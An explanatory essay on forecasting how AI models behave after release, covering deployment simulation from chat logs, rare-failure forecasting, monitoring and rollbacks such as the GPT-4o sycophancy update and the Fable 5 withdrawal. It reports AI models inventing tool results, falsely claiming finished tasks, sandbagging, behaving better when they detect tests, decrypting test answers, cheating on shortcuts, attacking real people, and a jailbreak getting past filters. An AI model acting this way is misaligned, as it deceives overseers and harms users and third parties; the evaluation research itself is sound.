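The conclusion does not follow from the three premises. For a forecast to hold, the relevant conditions must stay the same or change in ways the evaluator allowed for. A controller can bring this about, but it can also happen without one. Checking that a model is unchanged does not require control either. Anyone with a downloaded copy can compute a fingerprint of the file, a short code that in practice changes if any of the weights do, and compare it with the fingerprint of the version the evaluator tested. If the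 two match, the test results apply to those weights.

### A frozen copy and a changing service

Someone could copy an open-weight model onto a computer with no network connection, where the developer would have no control over it, and program it to answer the same thousand questions every night. The program would always pick the likeliest next word, so its answers would not be random, and it would clear its memory after each answer. An evaluator with the same weights, software and type of computer could then run the questions once and know every answer the copy would give next year.

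A defender of the argument could reply that the machine's owner has control, but the forecast doesn't depend on the owner's control. If the owner dies and the machine keeps running in a locked room that nobody can enter, the forecast is as good as before because the conditions are still the same, even though nobody has the power to keep them that way.

Few real deployments are like this. If the owner types in new questions, the evaluator has to guess what they will be. A program that keeps notes on its earlier work can also change its behavior while its weights stay fixed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents complete harmless tasks, save notes on how they had done them, and consult those notes in later tasks. They then gave the agents harmful web tasks. With no change to the weights, GPT-4o carried out 37% of these tasks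 without notes and 50% with them, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 17% to 23%. In a related experiment, they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, and the rates stayed close to those without notes, so the content of the notes was responsible for the increase.

A provider could have full control over a hosted model and use it constantly, with engineers changing the weights, the instructions or the filter each Monday in response to the previous week's complaints. Suppose an evaluator tests the model in early January and gets 99 refusals out of 100. By the end of March, the provider will have made about a dozen changes that nobody could have predicted in January. The provider can correct any fault it notices, but that doesn't help the evaluator forecast March's refusal rate.

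The provider could make the rate predictable by promising to keep it above 98% and testing every change before installing it, although other behavior might still vary from week to week.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company, after a long period of safe use, raises the number of requests customers may send per hour because customers have asked for it. Automated agents that used to stall after a few minutes now run continuously, and a political group uses them in a campaign to destabilize a small country. The company then ends the problem by restoring the limit for most customers. Both raising the limit and restoring it required control over the system.

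### When deviations grow

The frozen copy is predictable because nothing disturbs it. Real deployments face constant small disturbances, and whether a forecast survives them depends on what happens to each disturbance afterwards. A simple equation illustrates this:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here x(t) is the deviation of the model's behavior from the forecast at step t. A step might be a week of use or one generation of derivatives. The number a is the share of the deviation that carries over to the next step, and the noise is a new random disturbance at each step, with mean 0 and variance 1. The values of a below are invented, and no real deployment is this simple.

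If a is 0.8, a deviation of 10 shrinks to 8, then 6.4, and eventually disappears. If a is 1.2, it grows to 12, then 14.4, and so on. When the starting deviation is zero, the variance V of later deviations follows from

V(t+1) = a²·V(t) + 1

For a between −1 and 1, the variance settles at 1/(1 − a²). With a = 0.8, it settles at about 2.8, and the typical deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 1.7. With a = 1.2, the variance keeps growing, and the typical deviation is 9.2 after ten steps and 58 after twenty.

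Suppose a controller measures the deviation at every step and subtracts 0.7 times its value. The effective coefficient falls from 1.2 to 0.5, and the typical deviation stays near 1.15. In this case, the forecast is usable only with control. If a is 0.8 without control, lowering it to 0.5 reduces the typical deviation only from 1.7 to 1.15, so an evaluator could manage without control.

In AI deployment, deviations tend to disappear when people keep returning to the tested starting point. A new conversation starts with the original weights and an empty history, and someone who downloads the developer's file avoids the changes in other people's modified versions. Users may also abandon a modified version that works badly. Deviations can compound when people modify versions that others have already modified, when an agent learns from its own records, or when attackers share a successful method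 and others improve on it.

Experiments have found both patterns. *Drift No More?* (2025) used a similar equation for long conversations, with added terms for forces that pull a model back and for reminders from the user. The model's answers differed from a reference model's, but the difference fluctuated around a limited level rather than continuing to grow. However, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites research by Laban and others in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover.

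Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors cause more errors in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, and making the models larger did not fix this. But earlier mistakes did not affect models trained to reason before answering. In terms of the equation, this training had lowered *a*, and nobody had to monitor or correct the model while it worked.

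In some deployments the disturbances push mostly in one direction. When Zhao and colleagues let agents add to their notes as they worked, the rate of harmful actions rose quickly and then leveled off, and no model returned to its original level. The equation gives the same pattern if a is 0.8 and every step adds a constant push. The average deviation then settles at five times the push. The spread around that average doesn't change, so an evaluator who knows the size of the push can include it in the forecast. But in runs of more than 800 steps, the agents' safety declined further, and a forecast based on the plateau would have been too optimistic.

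*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that an agent that loses 1% of its safety compliance with each generation, too little for a check on any one generation to catch, will have lost about 40% after fifty generations (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). This is arithmetic, not a measurement. Anyone who knew the 1% rate could have forecast the 40% loss without any control over the agent.

The idea of predicting stable systems and controlling unstable ones predates AI. Around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann gave a talk at Princeton about using computers on the weather. The physicist Freeman Dyson later summed up the plan as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." The wording is Dyson's, not von Neumann's, as Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* notes. The plan failed for the weather because a small push to an unstable mass of air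 usually leads to another motion that is just as hard to predict. A controller has to know what a correction will do and make it in time.

The equation can include such imperfect control. In the table, a late correction uses an old measurement. A noisy correction adds its own random disturbance, with a variance of 3, as a hurried update to a model might.

| System | Typical deviation |
|---|---|
| a = 0.8, no correction | Settles near 1.7 |
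| a = 0.8, noisy correction to 0.5 | Settles near 2.3 |
| a = 1.2, no correction | 9.2 after ten steps, and growing |
| a = 1.2, prompt correction to 0.5 | Settles near 1.15 |
| a = 1.2, same correction one step late | Settles near 2.0 |
| a = 1.2, same correction two steps late | Grows without limit |

With a = 1.2, a delay of two steps is enough to make the correction fail. The controller responds to outdated deviations, so it pushes too hard or in the wrong direction, and the behavior swings more and more widely. With a = 0.8, the noisy corrections make the system less predictable than it would be without a controller. In this example, control helps the forecaster only if the variance of the correction noise is below about 1.1, which is slightly more than the noise the system already had.

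## Monitoring: checking forecasts against real use

A controller has to measure a model's behavior before correcting it, and those measurements can help a forecaster even if nobody corrects the model. Someone who can read a released model's conversations learns what people really ask, which a test author can only guess, and can count how often the model behaved as forecast. After a few dozen forecasts, these counts show how far to trust the next one. They can also show that a forecast of 10 harmful replies in every 100,000 was wrong, but they can hardly disprove a claim that a model is "low-risk."

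Such counts need many conversations. At a rate of 10 in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 replies will usually contain one case or none. A sample of 700,000 will contain about 70, and chance will typically change that number by only about 8.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI uses its logs to make forecasts as well as to check them. Most people who will use its next model already use the current one, so their conversations are a good guide to those the next model will have. Williams and colleagues call this method deployment simulation, and it has five steps.

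1. Take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Delete the current model's reply and have the new model write one instead, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior and count how many replies the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
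5. If the company releases the model, run the same grader on real conversations and compare.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip and then asked whether it had checked the train times. The simulation keeps both of the user's messages and GPT-5.2's travel plan, but GPT-5.4 answers the second message and might falsely claim to have checked. The simulation stops after that reply because nobody knows what the user would have written next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not improve the forecasts.

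Williams and colleagues studied the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They excluded business customers, API users and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only part of the traffic.

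The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern content, such as hate speech, help with violent crime or encouraging an unhealthy emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as claiming to be working in the background or inventing search results. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

The team filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic, filed new forecasts on April 20, and looked at the outcomes the next day. The published GPT-5.4 forecasts are therefore blind, made after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. For the earlier models, the team reconstructed what the method would have forecast.

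### How accurate the forecasts were

A company deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which kinds of misbehavior will become more common. OpenAI's usual evidence came from difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on content categories whose real rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

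Those percentages represent 12 of 13 cases for the simulation and 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Three of the six cases the difficult prompts missed concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction. When Williams and colleagues also counted smaller changes, the simulation still did better, but by a smaller margin. It was right in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the difficult prompts.

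The forecast rates were also roughly the right size. Across 60 pairs of a behavior and a model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

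A high correlation is easy to get, though, because some kinds of misbehavior are more than a hundred times as common as others. Anyone who knows that GPT-5.2 often overstated its certainty and rarely praised extremists can guess the same of GPT-5.4. In the published figures for GPT-5.4's 20 behaviors, the correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for the simulated rates and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

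Williams and colleagues tested this rival forecast, that nothing will change, with a standard score. If a forecast gives a behavior the probability p, and the grader flags K of N real replies, the forecast's loss is

loss = −[K·log p + (N − K)·log(1 − p)] / N

A lower loss means that the forecast gave the actual count a higher probability. The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average loss was no lower (p = 0.66). Its average loss was lower than that of a forecast from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't count this as confirmation because it corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The March 6 forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not clearly outperform either of the other two forecasts.

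A few behaviors decided the result. The rates in the table are per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning marked as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished a task it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
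| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in false statements about tools almost exactly, which a no-change forecast would have missed. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became somewhat more common. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A safety team cares most about large changes, which favors the simulation, but nobody knows before release which behaviors will change.

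The method also has to find kinds of misbehavior that nobody thought to forecast. In what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents this as a web search. The team's automatic search later found this behavior in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. It found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so the team concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 3 of 100,000 replies. That conclusion depends on the search never missing anything that appears at least ten times in the sample, and finding one fairly common behavior is weak evidence of that.

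### Changed users or an unrealistic test

Calculator hacking was also the largest miss among the forecasts for GPT-5.4. It turned out to be 21 times as common as the forecast.

A forecast of this kind can fail because people send the new model different requests, or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for its simulated rate of misbehavior on GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) for the simulated rate on its own, and r(5.4) for the real rate. Then

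forecast / actual = inputs × realism

inputs = r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)

realism = r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)

The inputs factor compares two simulations that differ only in the conversations, and the realism factor compares a simulation with real use on the same kind of conversations. Each factor is 1 if its source adds no error. The two errors can cancel if one factor is above 1 and the other is below.

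Most of the large errors arose because the simulation wasn't realistic enough. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst forecast for any behavior would have been off by about 2.5-fold, so poor realism must account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast of calculator hacking. The team suspects the cause was the software it used to generate the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed the problem.

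This is encouraging for forecasters, since engineers can improve a simulation but can't stop users from changing their habits. However, the four models were successive versions of one product, released over about seven months. Williams and colleagues warn that the result may not hold after a sudden jump in capability, because people would then start asking for new things.

Rates of misbehavior also changed when OpenAI had not released a new model. The rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than it did between that model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. The team can't tell how much of the weekly variation came from users, because OpenAI was updating the model's instructions in the same weeks, so the provider's use of its control made its own logs harder to interpret. The team now thinks forecasters should replay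 only the most recent conversations.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent's next step may depend on files and websites that have changed since the original session, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the evaluator is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results of the agent's actions. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, then showed a judge model a real and a simulated session and asked it which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood that day, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. After that, the judge picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

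### What an evaluator loses without the logs

Outside evaluators seldom get to read a company's logs. To find out how much this matters, Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators collected them by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100,000 openings from these conversations.

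The WildChat forecasts were off by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from OpenAI's recent logs. If the true rate is 20 in 100,000, a 1.75-fold error means a forecast of 11 or 35, and a 2.44-fold error means 8 or 49. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which model would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a good result given that the conversations were two or three years old and involved much weaker models.

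An outsider usually can't see the new model's reasoning either, which a grader needs to tell a deliberate falsehood from a mistake. When the team hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for honesty-related behaviors rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though that difference could be due to chance.

Without logs, an evaluator can still make a useful forecast but can't check it. Williams and colleagues know that the WildChat forecasts were off by 2.44-fold on average only because OpenAI could measure the real rates. An outsider who had made the same forecasts could not have told an error of 2.44-fold from one of 24-fold. They also couldn't have used the no-change forecast, which did well for GPT-5.4, because the previous model's rates come from the logs too. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than those of other companies, since all its conversations were with ChatGPT's models.

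The method also works for open-weight models. Anyone with enough hardware could download one, have it answer WildChat openings, and forecast how often unmodified copies will misbehave. A company that hosts the model could check the forecast against its own customers' conversations, but nobody could check it across all the copies in use.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Replaying old conversations reveals only behavior that occurs in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but a service with a million conversations a day would produce it about every ten days. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, live monitoring and deliberate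 attempts to make the model misbehave.

Jones and colleagues' method can forecast a failure that never occurred in the test. It uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to that query shows the behavior. An evaluator can often calculate a probability as low as one in a million without collecting a million replies, because the model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of each word in a particular harmful sentence gives the probability that the model writes that sentence.

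Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly that of the riskiest query in a sample of n. Jones and colleagues turn each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the mathematics of extreme values implies that the highest scores follow one of three patterns. In the pattern they expected and mostly found, the scores lie close to a straight line:

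log(1/n) = a·ψ(n) + b

Here ψ(n) is the score corresponding to Q(n). They fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger n. This assumes that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In base 10, −log Q(n) falls from 6 to 4, or two-thirds of its earlier value. Another tenfold increase in queries should bring it to 2.67, and the next to 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then produce the behavior about once in 60 tries, even though the evaluator may have seen no failures among the 1,000 test queries.

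Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on two Claude models from 2024, and on versions of both from before safety training, using requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had another model write 100,000 requests for each substance, and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been off by many powers of ten.

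Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because a developer may rely on them when deciding to release a model. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

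Monitoring could help with the method's main weakness, its assumption that future queries will resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues suggest calculating elicitation probabilities for real queries as they arrive and using them to update the line. The highest probability so far would then show how close the model is to its first failure, and the line would show roughly how many more queries it can answer at low risk. This could give a warning before a failure happens, whereas most monitoring counts failures afterward. It requires access to the queries and the model's word probabilities, but not the ability to change the model.

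### Models that recognize a test

A test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it recognizes the test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities (sandbagging) and models that appear safer and more cooperative than they are. Recognizing a test can also raise a model's capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model, while looking for obscure facts on the web, worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

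Most tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of tests, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, largely because of their format, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer under a specific file name. It also labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. In the real conversations it labeled this way, the user was often trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

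A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found such statements in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests, 26.8% in another, and 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

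In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation that an older model began, and the difference in style might reveal that it is being tested. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 suggest that this is not yet a problem. GPT-5.4's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies and 2.2 of every 100,000 real ones.

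Models' awareness that they are being tested has been rising quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts it at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro can also recognize tests.

If a model almost always suspects it is being tested, evaluators have very few unsuspecting cases for comparison, so test results alone can hardly show how suspicion affects its behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes Anthropic for leaving this question open for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. According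 to cheema, Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful actions more common and that adding it made them rarer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have a flaw, so its low cheating rate on obvious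 traps may be a poor predictor of its behavior in everyday work.

OpenAI's own data suggest the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong. The gap between test and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

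A model may also behave badly because it believes its situation isn't real. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later reconstructions, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to take bad behavior in a test seriously even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

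Since awareness can push results in either direction, an evaluator can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin. The most direct way to measure the gap is to compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, which requires production logs.

### Seeing without steering

Suppose a regulator can read every conversation on a hosted model but can't change anything. An evaluator has forecast 10 harmful replies a day with the provider's filter running, and for two weeks the regulator counts about 10 a day. Then somebody publishes a way of rewording requests that gets past the filter, and the count rises to 40. The regulator can see when the forecast stopped being accurate and issue a new one of 40 a day. Bringing the number back to 10 requires repairing the filter, which only the provider can do.

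UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. Monitoring prevents harm only through these responses. A regulator whose report persuades the provider to repair a filter also influences the model, but only through the provider's control over it.

Someone who observes a system every week can forecast the following week well without intervening, even if the system is unstable. In the earlier equation, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise, an observer who sees this week's deviation x(t) can forecast next week's as a·x(t). Only the new noise is unknown, so the typical error is 1, whether a is 0.8 or 1.2. For a forecast ten weeks ahead, the typical error is 1.7 if a is 0.8, but 9.2 if a is 1.2.

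These weekly forecasts don't make the evaluator's pre-release forecast more accurate. If a is 1.2, that forecast goes wrong equally fast with or without an observer, and the company based its release decision on it. If the company hosts the model, it can act on the newer forecasts. If it has published the weights, the newer forecasts can serve as warnings to other people, but they come too late for the release decision.

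The logs show only how the model behaved while the provider maintained it as usual, so a regulator would also need dated records of every change to the weights, instructions and filters. An observer who doesn't know about a change may blame its effect on the evaluator or credit it to the model.

Even with complete logs, the check depends on how well the grader detects misbehavior. Deployment simulation uses the same grader for the forecast and the check, so if the grader misses some kind of deception, both numbers will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate. Williams and colleagues rely on the model's written reasoning to detect several kinds of dishonesty, and they warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested new models before release and found that many of the properties that let monitors catch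 misbehavior are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

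## Rollback and updates: the power to change a released model

When monitoring reveals a problem in a hosted model, the provider can respond with what O'Brien and colleagues call deployment corrections. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists them: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can send requests, switching off a feature or ability, forbidding a type of use, and shutting the model down. A provider can combine these measures and should decide beforehand how serious a problem must be to trigger each one.

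Each correction also changes the system that the evaluator tested. A provider that can change a released model can bring its behavior back in line with the forecast, or ship an update that makes the forecast wrong. OpenAI did both with GPT-4o within six days in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the next year released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that to make such an update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model. Part of the training uses several reward signals to score the model's replies and makes the model more likely to write the kinds of reply that score well.

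The April 2025 update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model showed what researchers call sycophancy. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

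Before OpenAI released the combined model, automated tests of its behavior generally looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like it, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured whether users approved of the replies, and the new reward signal had trained the model to win their approval.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because its test results were good, and later said this was the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials.

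OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched how people used it, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a provider places before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

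The rollback made the model more predictable as well as less sycophantic. OpenAI had already seen how the previous version behaved with the same users, so it could forecast that version's behavior better than a newly trained replacement's. The Sunday night prompt was faster, but staff had had little time to test the model with those instructions.

People outside the company knew much less. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model kept its name throughout. Users couldn't tell which version they had, and researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

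### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

OpenAI chose to restore the old GPT-4o. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew a three-day-old model because of a US government order.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters that block potentially dangerous cybersecurity requests and, as a precaution, many that are probably harmless. Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards without finding a method that bypassed them broadly. Anthropic still said at the launch that no safeguard was perfect and that somebody would probably find such a method eventually.

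Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past the filters. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down…* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on Thursday, June 11. At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a directive to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

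Anthropic objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the vulnerabilities minor and said other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling every model with a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration, which would mean the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have.

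The government's view is harder to establish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that officials had published neither the order nor the reason for it. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Reuters saw a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models. The same report cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

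David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public account. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks rejected the claim that the bypass was minor, saying it let people operate what he regarded as a cyberweapon. An official told Axios that other models posed less risk because none was as capable as Mythos. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's tests.

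Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new filter. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's AI testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

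The repair made some forecasts inaccurate but not others. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the model can still find the vulnerabilities and that the filter only recognizes the request. A forecast of what the model can do was therefore as good in July as in June. But an earlier forecast of how often the public service would comply with that kind of request was far too high, and one of how often it would turn away an honest programmer was too low.

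Anthropic had said at the launch that its safeguards were imperfect, so the bypass did not contradict its claims. The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was and had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily other people could discover the method. Evaluators could then make testable forecasts, for instance that nobody will find a bypass above a certain score within three months.

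Fable 5 also shows that a provider may not have final control over its own model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long held that using software remotely was not an export, so an evaluator had no precedent for such an order. British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, according to a member of parliament whom Nolan quotes. They could not have learned from any test of the model that it would be unavailable for more than two weeks.

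### How much harm a rollback prevents

Suppose a newly released model gives 1,000 bad outputs a day that nobody had forecast. The provider takes three days to notice and one day to roll it back. The total is

1,000 × (3 + 1) = 4,000

These numbers are invented, but the times are close to those for GPT-4o. Now suppose the developer had published the weights instead. Nobody can recall the copies, so the bad outputs continue until people lose interest in the model. If use falls by half every 90 days, the number on day t is 1,000 × 2^(−t/90), and adding up all the days gives

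1,000 × 90 / ln 2 ≈ 130,000

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The provider's ability to withdraw the model prevents about 97% of the bad outputs.

Most of this benefit depends on noticing the problem soon. The table assumes that use of the hosted model would also halve every 90 days.

| Time until the model is gone | Bad outputs | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 3,900 | 97% |
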